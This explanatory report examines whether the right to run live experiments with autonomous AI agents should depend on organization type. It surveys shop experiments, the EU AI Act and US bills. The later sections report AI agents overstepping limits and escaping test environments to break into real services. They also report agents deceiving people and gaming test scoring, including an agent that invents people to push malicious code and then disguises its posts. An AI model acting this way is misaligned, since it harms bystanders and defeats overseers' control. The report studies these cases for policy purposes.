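# Restricting which organizations may run live experiments with autonomous AI agents

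## What is a live experiment with an AI agent, and who runs them?

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions, with little human direction at each step. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent asked to book a flight will search for fares, fill in the airline's form and pay, and a person may see only the result. Developers test agents mostly in closed settings, but some also run live experiments, in which agents interact with people and computer systems outside the test. The policy question is whether permission to run live experiments should depend on whether the applicant is an AI company, a university, a government evaluator, a nonprofit or a private individual. No known law sorts agent experiments in quite this way, so much of the argument must draw on fields such as biosafety and medicine, where governments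 have long decided who may do risky research.

An agent is built around a model, now usually a language model, which on its own only turns text into more text. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses "agent" to mean this model plus whatever gives it basic functions, such as a memory. The model reads its instructions and writes a command, such as a web search or a price change. The software around it carries out the command and returns the result as text, and the model then writes the next command. The agent's tools determine what it can attempt, and its permissions determine which attempts go through. An agent with a browser can look up a wholesaler's prices, and if it also has a saved bank card, it can buy the stock. Both tools and permissions are chosen by the operator, the person or organization that starts the agent and controls its access. The danger therefore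 depends on these choices as well as on the model. If two people run the same model, one with read-only web search and the other with an email account and a bank login, only the second is likely to cause concern.

A live experiment is a trial run to learn how an AI agent behaves when its actions can affect real people or systems outside the experiment. A bystander is a person or organization affected by an experiment without having joined it. Bystanders are most common in public environments, which are settings shared with people who did not agree to take part, such as the open web, a public code repository, a social network or a shop.

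A closed simulation, like a live experiment, is run to learn something, but its agents do not act in the real world. *We let AI agents break the rules on Black Friday* (Dumey, 2026) describes a simulation in which one agent stole a television and another called the police.

An ordinary product launch also exposes strangers to an agent's actions, but its purpose is to sell something rather than study it. The two purposes can overlap, since companies learn from every launch. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, opened a store called Andon Market in San Francisco in 2026, which the trade site blooloop described as both a retail outlet and a live experiment. In September the firm began offering outsiders Pion, the software that runs Andon's own businesses, as a "research preview" with a waiting list. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026)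 quotes the announcement, which gives the aim as "many more real-world experiments across many more domains" than the firm could run itself. Pion is therefore a product for its customers and a source of experiments for Andon Labs. Because purpose depends on intentions, a firm that dislikes the rules for experiments can call its experiment a product.

### Project Vend

In the best-known example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs in spring 2025 to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge, some stackable baskets and an iPad for checkout. Under its instructions, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

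Claudius had narrower permissions than its job suggests. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and chat with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its email tool could not send real email. Messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesaler without telling the agent. They also restocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

The agent, Claudius, found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful substances, but it ran the shop poorly. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, which had become an office joke, for less than it had paid. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers, and for a time it told people to send payment to an account that did not exist.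 On March 31, it reported a conversation about restocking with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. The next morning it announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that software cannot wear clothes, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic published the shop's finances only as a chart, but the business magazine Inc. reported that its net worth fell from roughly $1,000 to around $770.

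Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second round, in which the company used newer models and gave the agent, Claudius, a web browser, a customer database, a view of what each item had cost and a way to collect payment before ordering. Claudius still had no means of paying, so a human had to check every purchase. A second agent, Seymour Cash, joined as chief executive, and new shops opened in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic gives no total, but in one message Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000 and miscalculated the difference. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but Cash also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic gives more credit for the improvement to instructions that made Claudius check prices and delivery times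 before quoting them.

Some of the remaining failures raised legal problems. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until a colleague intervened.

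By then Anthropic's staff had grown bored with tricking the shop, so the company handed it to reporters in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Anthropic wanted a hostile setting that it did not control. The journalists talked the agent into giving away its whole inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Futurism's *King Claudius* reports that the team shut the machine down after three weeks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) puts the loss at over $1,000, although the headline of the Journal article it cites gives the figure as hundreds of dollars.

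The sums are trivial, as Gardhouse and colleagues say. It matters more that the system had been doing fairly well among the developer's own staff but failed within weeks among reporters, who had a reason to break it. A bankrupt vending machine makes a better story than a solvent one, so the loss is not a good forecast for an ordinary shop, but the good results in the developer's office clearly did not carry over.

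The first round barely qualifies as a live experiment in the strict sense. The agent could not email anyone outside, its wholesaler was an actor, and its customers worked for the company running the test. The Journal's reporters also knew they were dealing with an AI agent. Andon Labs came closer to involving real bystanders with its wider network, which by August 2025 had seven machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies and more than 500 users. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a customer who pretended to have a million dollars to spend on new language-processing algorithms. The agent tried to email MIT's computer science laboratory to ask about licensing some, but a human reviewer blocked the message, which would otherwise have taken up the time of someone at MIT.

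An experiment in Stockholm in April 2026 removed most of the protections around the agent. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, $21,000 and a café. Mona advertised for staff on LinkedIn, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and bought 3,000 rubber gloves. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000. Job applicants, bakers, permit officials and passers-by all dealt with the agent or its decisions, and probably few of them had agreed to take part in an experiment.

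Employees are a harder case. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the two workers the agent chose at the San Francisco store and guarantees their pay. That is a real protection, but a clerk who takes a job has agreed to work, which is not quite the same as agreeing to be part of an experiment.

### Why not stay in the laboratory?

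Before the Project Vend fridge, Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a test in which language models run a simulated vending business. Anthropic gives the limits of such simulations as part of the reason for Project Vend. A simulation contains only the customers its designers thought of, and they probably would not have anticipated onion futures.

A later test on about 25 Fortune journalists shows the same thing. The staff tried predictable tricks on the agent, including a forged letter on hotel notepaper, and Lichtenberg reports that it refused them. But dozens of requests arriving together overwhelmed the agent. It lost track of orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before the event.

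This is a good argument for testing agents on real people, but a weaker one for testing them on people who have not agreed, because nearly all of these surprises came from volunteers. The case for involving bystanders is that some questions concern what people do when they do not know about the test, such as whether a wholesaler will notice that an order makes no sense, or whether a volunteer who maintains free software will accept an agent's contribution or waste a weekend on it. People who are told in advance will behave differently. Andon Labs concedes a version of this problem in its own offices, where users try to fool the agents several times a day. Their attempts help find faults but make the test less realistic, and a more capable model might recognize how odd its situation is. Only a live experiment can answer some questions, then, though probably fewer than people suggest when they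 appeal to "real-world data" in general.

### Who runs them

Most developers of AI agents are companies. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes an index of 67 agents in which 73% of the developers were companies rather than academic institutions. But this figure doesn't show who runs experiments, because anyone with access to a model can experiment with an agent that somebody else built.

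AI companies run live experiments to learn whether their agents work and how they fail, ideally before customers encounter the failures. Anthropic also wanted to know, more broadly, whether an AI system could earn money without supervision. University researchers tend to study people as much as agents, asking whether users can spot an agent, whether they trust it, and how a community changes once agents join it. Government evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, look for dangerous abilities and check whether safeguards hold. Nonprofits such as METR, a research group that measures how long a task agents can complete, independently check companies' claims. Individuals' motives range from serious research to curiosity, and at least one of the incidents of 2026 began with a private operator.

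Andon Labs does not fit neatly into any of these categories because it is a private company that evaluates other companies' models and also runs shops. Project Vend involved several organizations. An AI company supplied the model, a startup ran the equipment and, in the last round, a newspaper provided the premises and the customers. Anyone sorting experiments by type of organization must first decide which of the organizations involved to classify.

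### Four kinds of rule

A type rule grants or refuses permission according to the kind of organization that applies. In California, for example, only certain nonprofits may run a public raffle, and a business may not, even if its owner is honest. A type rule for AI agents might allow universities and government evaluators to run live experiments, but not individuals.

A speed limit works differently, since it binds the haulage firm and the retired teacher alike. It is an activity rule, which depends on what the experiment does and whom it can reach, whoever runs it. Under such a rule the first round of Project Vend, with its dummy email tool, would face lighter treatment than the Stockholm café. (Real rules often mix the two. The exemption for ambulances is a small type rule inside a speed limit.)

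A duty rule lets anyone apply but requires those who do to meet set obligations. Almost anyone in England may keep a dog, for example, but the keeper must have it microchipped and keep the contact details up to date. For AI agents, the duty might be to have a person review outgoing messages, the safeguard that stopped an email from reaching MIT.

Under the consent rule, the owner of each system the agent touches decides whether to admit it. The Journal agreed to host Claudius, but MIT had not agreed to anything, so the agent would have needed MIT's permission before writing.

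All but the last of these usually involve registering with an authority, notifying it, or getting a licence from it. Registration is entry on an official list. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could be linked to a person or company who can answer for them, much as number plates and registries link a car to a driver. Notification means telling the authority about a particular event, usually beforehand. People planning a protest march in England, for example, must normally give the police written notice but do not need a permit. A licence, such as a driving licence, requires approval before the activity starts, and the authority can refuse it. Some schemes called "registration" involve inspections and refusals, so they are in effect licences. A duty rule can work with a register that is open to everyone, but a type rule has no effect unless somebody has the power to turn applicants away.

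## Who decides today which organizations may run one?

Nobody decides who may run most live experiments with AI agents. Anyone with access to a model and a little money can put an agent on the open web without asking permission. Ordinary law covers what the agent does, so its operator may have to answer for a fraud or a break-in, but only afterwards. Permission in advance comes mainly from the European Union, which has a permit for testing certain AI systems on real people, and from AI companies, which choose who may use their most capable models.

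### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024 and applies in stages, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, sets heavy requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and sets light requirements or none for the rest.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, as worded in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts "any research, testing or development activity" until the system goes on the market or into service. A firm can therefore build an agent, run it for a year against simulated customers and discard it without the Act applying. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The firm would lose the exemption by moving its agent from simulated customers to real ones.

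Losing the exemption puts the test back under the AI Act, but the firm usually doesn't need a permit, because the Act's permit, in Article 60, is for high-risk systems. A firm testing a low-risk agent in a real shop only has to follow some of the Act's other rules.

Universities may also qualify for the exemption in Article 2(6), which covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. According to a recital (an explanatory note at the front of the law) in the online AI Act Explorer, any other system stays under the Act even when researchers use it for research. So an agent that a university builds purely to study agents may be outside the Act, while a commercial agent that it borrows for the same study is covered. It is less clear whether the Act applies when the university tests its research-only agent on the public, because the exception for real-world testing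 is in Article 2(8), not Article 2(6). Interoperable Europe, an EU site for public administrations, reports that stakeholders have asked the European Commission to clarify how the research exemptions work in practice.

### How to apply for a test

Under Article 60, as reproduced in AI Act Explorer's *Article 60*, only "providers or prospective providers" of high-risk systems can apply. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and launches it under their own name, whether for money or for free. Individuals, companies, public authorities and other bodies all qualify on the same terms. Someone who wants to study a system but does not intend to launch it cannot apply.

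The applicant writes a plan setting out the test's aims, methods, location, duration, the people involved and how the test will be monitored. It submits the plan to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) in the country where the test will take place. An applicant from outside the EU also needs a legal representative inside it.

The authority must approve both the plan and the test. If it does not answer within 30 days, both count as approved, except in countries whose law does not recognize tacit approval. There, the applicant must wait for a decision. Thirty days is not long for a small office to assess an unfamiliar agent. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise, which governments are struggling to pay for. In countries that allow tacit approval, a high-risk agent could therefore be tested among the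 public without the authority having read the plan.

The applicant must also register the test in an EU database under its own number, and the European Commission's *Annex IX* requires the applicant to keep the entry up to date. The entry gives the names and contact details of those running the test, a short description of the system and its purpose, a summary of the plan, and notice of any suspension or early end. Tests in policing, migration and border control go into a secure section of the database, and tests in critical infrastructure go on a national register. Only the Commission and the surveillance authorities can read the other entries, unless the provider agrees to publish them. Without that agreement, a shopkeeper who suspects that a customer is part of a test cannot look it up.

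A test may last only as long as its objectives require, up to six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more months after notifying the authority and explaining why. These limits suit a trial with a defined end but would not suit Andon Market, which is presumably meant to stay open.

Participants must first give informed consent. Under Article 61, the provider has to explain the purpose of the test, any likely inconvenience, how long it will last, the right to refuse or leave, and how to have the system's decisions reversed or ignored. Participants get a dated copy of their consent. Police can test without consent where asking for it would defeat the test, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards.

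These consent rules work fairly well for a system that scores job applicants, because the provider has a list of the applicants and can ask each of them. They work badly for an agent, because nobody knows at the start whom it will contact. The Act requires consent from "subjects", which it defines as natural persons who participate in the test. A wholesale company that receives a strange order is not a natural person, so it can never be a subject. The clerk who opens the email is a subject only if opening an email counts as participating. Most bystanders have no right to refuse if "participates" is read narrowly, but on a broad reading the agent could hardly write to anyone new, and many experiments would be impossible. The wording of the Act doesn't settle the point, though the Commission could do so when it specifies what a testing plan must contain.

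Another condition raises a similar difficulty. People must be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. An employer can discard a ranking of candidates, but a message that forty people have read or an order for 3,000 rubber gloves is harder to take back.

Once a test is running, participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and can demand that the provider delete their data. The authority can require information and carry out unannounced inspections, remotely or on site. The provider must report any serious incident and fix the problem immediately, or else suspend or end the test. Under Article 76, the authority can also suspend or end a test, or order changes to it. The provider is liable under ordinary liability law for any damage the test causes.

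Organizations have an incentive to apply for the permit. Under the definition of real-world testing, a test that meets all the conditions of Article 60 does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service. Without that protection, testing a hiring agent on real job applicants may amount to a launch, which brings the full set of duties on high-risk systems. So the permit restricts the organization but also lets it try an unfinished product on the public before the product complies with the rules for finished ones.

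### What changed in 2026

The permit originally covered only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, education, credit, policing and the administration of justice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended it to AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, which have their own EU safety laws. The stated aim was to foster innovation. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, and Article 60 has applied since August 2, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*.

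The omnibus also added Article 60a, for products that the AI Act mostly leaves to other laws, such as cars, aircraft, trains and now machinery. Each member state decides whether to allow real-world tests of these products. If it does, it must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The framework must include a testing plan agreed between the provider and the authority, and it carries over most of Article 60, including the rules on consent, the time limit, inspections and liability. It leaves out approval by silence, the EU registration and the condition that people must be able to reverse the system's decisions. Omitting that condition makes sense for vehicles, because a lorry's decision to brake can't be reversed. The same problem would arise with an agent that spends money, but Article 60 still applies the condition to those agents.

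The omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk, to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for products. The permit to test is therefore in force well before the duties that give firms a reason to seek it. Until December 2027, a firm with a hiring agent could launch it and face few of the Act's duties, so it seems unlikely that many would apply instead for a six-month test with consent forms and inspections.

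Every EU member state must have a regulatory sandbox by August 2, 2027, which will give providers another route. In a sandbox, firms develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. The Commission adopted the detailed rules in November, and Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian guide to EU legislation, reproduces their recitals. Any provider or prospective provider may apply. Authorities choose among applicants by how novel the system is, how much regulators could learn from the project, how far it serves the public interest and how mature the proposal is. Projects can include real-world tests. Small and medium-sized firms with an office in the EU get priority, and most of them pay nothing. The authority must give reasons for a refusal, and applicants can appeal.

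The EU's priority for small firms is a mild rule based on the type of organization. The EU worried that only large companies could afford the paperwork. Most proposals to restrict experiments instead favor established institutions, usually on the assumption that they are safer.

### A company, a university and a hobbyist

Suppose a company, a university and a hobbyist have each built an agent that screens job applications, and each wants to test it and intends to release it. All three are prospective providers of a high-risk system, so they face the same requirements for a plan and consent forms, the same 30-day period and the same liability. The Act makes no allowance for the hobbyist's lack of the legal staff that the company has.

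When a university wants to study an agent that a company is about to launch, the company can apply for the EU's permit but the university cannot, because it is not going to launch anything. The university can join as a partner if the company invites it. (Article 60 lets a provider test together with "deployers", the organizations that will use the system, under a written agreement on who is responsible for what.) An independent nonprofit or a government evaluator is in the same position. Many people would trust these organizations most to test an agent honestly, but they can use the permit only if the company whose product they are testing cooperates.

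A hobbyist who uses a bought agent for fun has the lightest obligations under the Act. He is probably not its provider, because he did not develop it, and the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. If he builds his own agent around somebody else's model and starts using it under his own name, he may become a provider. The Act's definitions are meant for a market in which firms sell finished systems to customers, and they are harder to apply when one person can assemble an agent in an evening.

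None of this applies to most experiments, however, because most agents are not high-risk. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its substantive duties apply only to systems that are part of certain regulated products or serve one of the eight areas in Annex III. A vending machine is in neither group, nor is an agent that contributes to free software, posts on a forum or haggles with a wholesaler. The classification depends on the provider's intended use, and providers of general-purpose agents typically intend them for whatever the user has in mind.

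The Stockholm café, which opened before Article 60 applied, shows how uneven the results can be. If Andon Labs opened it today, the café's AI agent, Mona, could order stock, write to officials and lose money without a permit. But Mona also advertised for staff, and Annex III covers AI systems for recruitment, including those that place targeted job advertisements. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines extend the high-risk class to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Mona's hiring could therefore bring the experiment under Article 60, which would require Andon Labs to get consent from the job applicants but not from the bakers who dealt with Mona.

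The Act ranks harms by the sector in which they happen. This is partly reasonable, since losing a job because of a faulty agent is worse than receiving a silly order for bread. But the main danger from an agent may come from what it can access, and Annex III does not cover an agent with a stolen password and no particular purpose. The omnibus does mention agentic AI, in a table of codes for inspection bodies, under "other emerging AI technologies".

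### American bills and laws

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 60. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced on July 21, 2026, comes closest to putting agents on a register, though it is mainly a competition measure. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, explains that large online platforms would have to admit a user's agent on the same terms as the user, and could not simply shut out agents made by rivals. In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, before the agent used the platform's interface. The FTC could remove providers that broke the rules from the register.

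The discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), released in June, would let almost anyone register, though the introduced version may differ. Any entity that offers or operates such agents counts as a provider, including a user who runs one solely for himself. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves, and it or a certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. A platform that turned an agent away on security grounds would have to explain why to the provider and the FTC, and the provider could appeal to the FTC.

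The draft sets duties and requires registration, but a graduate student could register on the same terms as Amazon. It would do little for bystanders. Its duties protect the agent's own user, whose data the agent must keep safe and whose interests it must not harm, but not a seller whom the agent pesters. They also apply only on platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, so an experiment on a small newsletter would not need to be registered.

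The bill might even weaken the protection bystanders have now. At present, a platform can try to keep all agents out, which is a rough consent rule. Under the bill, a researcher with a registered agent could claim access to a large platform as a user's delegate, and the platform could refuse only on limited grounds such as security or repeated fraud.

Warner introduced the bill on the day that OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and he cited the incident in support of the bill. The incident is only loosely related to the bill, because registration would cover agents that access services openly, and OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in a sealed test. Davis Wright Tremaine mentions a companion bill, the Secure AI Development Act, which would require developers to test advanced models securely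 before release and would set up a voluntary system for reporting incidents. That bill addresses what went wrong more directly, but it is also only a proposal.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill that would impose a pause and create a new regulator. As its title suggests, it targets AI far more capable than people. A pause on building such systems would limit which models anyone could experiment with in future, but it would not determine who may put today's models in charge of a shop.

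State law is further along. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both place their main duties on companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. In California, they must also send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This is the closest either law comes to covering live experiments.

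Neither law requires a company to get permission before it runs an experiment. The thresholds for harm are also very high. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A café that loses $10,000 and irritates its suppliers does not meet this definition.

The threshold depends on size rather than type, so a university or nonprofit with enough revenue and a large enough model could in theory meet it. In practice it covers a handful of companies. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in 2025, also distinguished by type, exempting accredited universities insofar as they were doing academic research. This exemption freed universities from duties imposed on developers but did not give them a special right to experiment.

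### China and the United Kingdom

China published opinions on intelligent agents in May 2026. In Chinese government, an "opinion" is a formal policy document rather than a commentary, but it is not a law. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, only higher-ranking instruments, such as laws and State Council regulations, can create a lasting national licence, and ordinary policy documents cannot create a licence of any kind. The opinions therefore cannot by themselves require anyone to get a permit for an experiment. Chinese officials may well follow them when applying binding rules, and a company that depends on official goodwill would be unwise to ignore them. But they are guidance, and they are weak evidence that China already licenses agent experiments by type of organization.

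British law restricts which organizations may run such an experiment, but only in finance. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it is a crime for a firm to carry on certain activities as a business in the UK, such as advising on investments or arranging them, unless it is authorized or exempt. In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, stated that calling a firm a technology provider does not remove the need for authorization.

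The statement matters for experiments because an AI startup would call itself a "technology provider". If its agent gives customers investment advice, the startup needs authorization just as a stockbroker does, and so would a university spin-off. The requirement depends on the activity rather than on whether the organization is a company or a charity. The regulator does license particular organizations, and it closely examines an applicant's staff, money and systems before granting a licence. Someone who lets an agent speculate with his own savings, and does not do so as a business, will generally not need authorization.

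### The companies' own gate

In practice, the companies that make the models refuse people access to powerful agents more often than any other organizations do. An access programme is a company's scheme for choosing who may use its most capable models, or use them with some safeguards removed.

Anthropic's rule is close to a type rule. In November 2026 it released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and is generally available. Claude Mythos 5.2 is available by application to organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research. The criteria cover both the applicant's work and the kind of applicant it is. A hospital laboratory has a much stronger claim than a teenager who finds security holes as a hobby, even if she is better at it.

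When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, individual users could verify their identity to get fewer refusals on security work, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to a further, invitation-only programme. The scheme relies on identifying the individual user so that OpenAI can hold that person to its rules, which makes it closer to a duty rule. A researcher working alone can get access by proving who they are, though perhaps not to everything.

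Both schemes have a sensible purpose, because a model that can find weaknesses in a bank's computers is useful both to the people who defend them and to thieves. But the companies designed these schemes to prevent misuse in a few dangerous fields, not to protect bystanders from experiments. A researcher who wants an agent to run a shop, join a forum or write to a thousand bakeries can use an ordinary model under the ordinary terms of service. The company does not ask for a testing plan, though it may suspend the account if it notices a breach of those terms.

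The gate also doesn't restrict the company that owns it. Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to run Project Vend, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own. The firms with the strongest models, and the earliest access to them, are exempt, so it would be strange to say that this system controls risky experiments.

A researcher whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns down can ask the company to reconsider, but she has no regulator to appeal to on the merits, because companies are generally free to choose their customers within the limits of discrimination and competition law. Applicants have more recourse in the EU's sandboxes, where the authority must give reasons and hear an appeal, and even under Warner's draft, which would let the FTC overrule a platform. This matters most for researchers who want to examine the company's own models, since the company then decides who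 may find fault with it. Even without bad faith, a busy company will probably approve people it already knows.

She can also use a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computer, where the developer has no account to suspend and no log to inspect. With some further training, they can often stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. The developer can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but it cannot take the file back. A hosting company might still cut off a user who rents its machines if it found out what they were doing, but nobody can refuse a user who runs the model at home.

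## Does the type of organization predict how safely an experiment is run?

Restricting experiments by type of organization makes sense only if the type is a good guide to how carefully an organization will run them. In 2025 and 2026, tests and experiments by government institutes, universities, AI companies and individuals all affected people who had not agreed to take part. The results do not closely match how most people would probably rank these groups by trust, with government institutes and universities above AI companies, and unknown individuals last.

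### Two attacks on volunteers

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, free software for drawing charts. According to Longterm Wiki, the change was meant to cut one operation from about 21 millionths of a second to 13. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down because the project accepts contributions only from people. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping", according to AI Incident Database's *Scott Shambaugh*.

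Only the person running the agent had approved it. Shambaugh discovered the attack because it was about him, and he made it public himself. By February 12, two days after the agent submitted its code, the programmer Willison (2026) had linked to his account. Nobody could identify the operator at first. The operator later came forward, according to one of Shambaugh's headlines in the AI Incident Database, but by then Shambaugh had dealt with most of the consequences. These included news coverage with quotations that an AI had made up, according to an article from the Casualty Actuarial Society.

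Five months later, an agent run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did something similar and worse, so a rule against private individuals looks less reasonable than it would on the earlier evidence alone. AISI was testing how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond the test and acted against real people and organizations, 19 times in all. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

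AISI set the conditions itself, and its account mentions no outside approval. It deliberately left internet access open so the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full capabilities. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

The agents' activity began on July 25. On July 28 AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic, and within about an hour staff had stopped every run. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. It published its account on August 4 and said that METR would review the incident. AISI probably responded best of all the organizations discussed here. But its agent had already spent up to three days approaching strangers, and a project maintainer like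 Shambaugh, not AISI's security team, checked the malicious code and rejected it.

AISI's figures also show that the model made a large difference, even though the organization and the general design of the test stayed the same. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44 runs combined. The percentages are rough because some later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind.

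### Two companies and a contractor

OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The tasks it set were so hard that some may have been impossible. The agents shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's scoring system. Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that outside investigators counted 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents took credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) also found that they had used accounts on four other services.

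OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test. According to the company's technical report, the staff on call advised that stopping the run "was not required." In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it, closed some of the gaps and let testing resume on July 7. The attack peaked between July 11 and July 13.

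Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an AI agent had attacked the company and that the company had informed law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Another internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI's investigators to their own agents, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility on July 21.

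OpenAI then locked away the model that had led the attack, held back its largest planned training run and let outsiders examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of that review. Two of the reviewers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI. Their review covered June 26 to July 13, so it left out the first warnings in May and the week after the attack, when OpenAI had not yet realized what its agents had done.

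OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that among 141,006 test runs, there were three incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of real organizations. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two firms. In the incident that Anthropic considered the most serious, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded.

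The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic identified all three on July 24, notified the organizations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The two organizations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked Anthropic to name the companies, and it declined. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a batch of records that its search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, but after a longer investigation it concluded that Claude had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that its targets were real.

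Anthropic wrote that it would handle the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone." That was decent, but it leaves open who was responsible. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that an OpenAI model being tested at Irregular also got onto the internet by mistake and into a real website. The same contractor was therefore involved in incidents at two leading AI companies. A rule that favored AI companies as a type would have to specify whether it also covers their contractors. Including contractors would extend the permission to firms that the regulator may never have examined, while excluding them would leave the companies with fewer outside testers.

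These two cases have a more basic problem as tests of a rule based on organization type. OpenAI and Anthropic both thought they were running closed tests, so a rule about live experiments would not have required either to ask permission. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments. If so, a regulator who wants to protect bystanders would have to look at tests of powerful agents even when the operator does not expect the agents to reach anybody.

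### A university and a nonprofit

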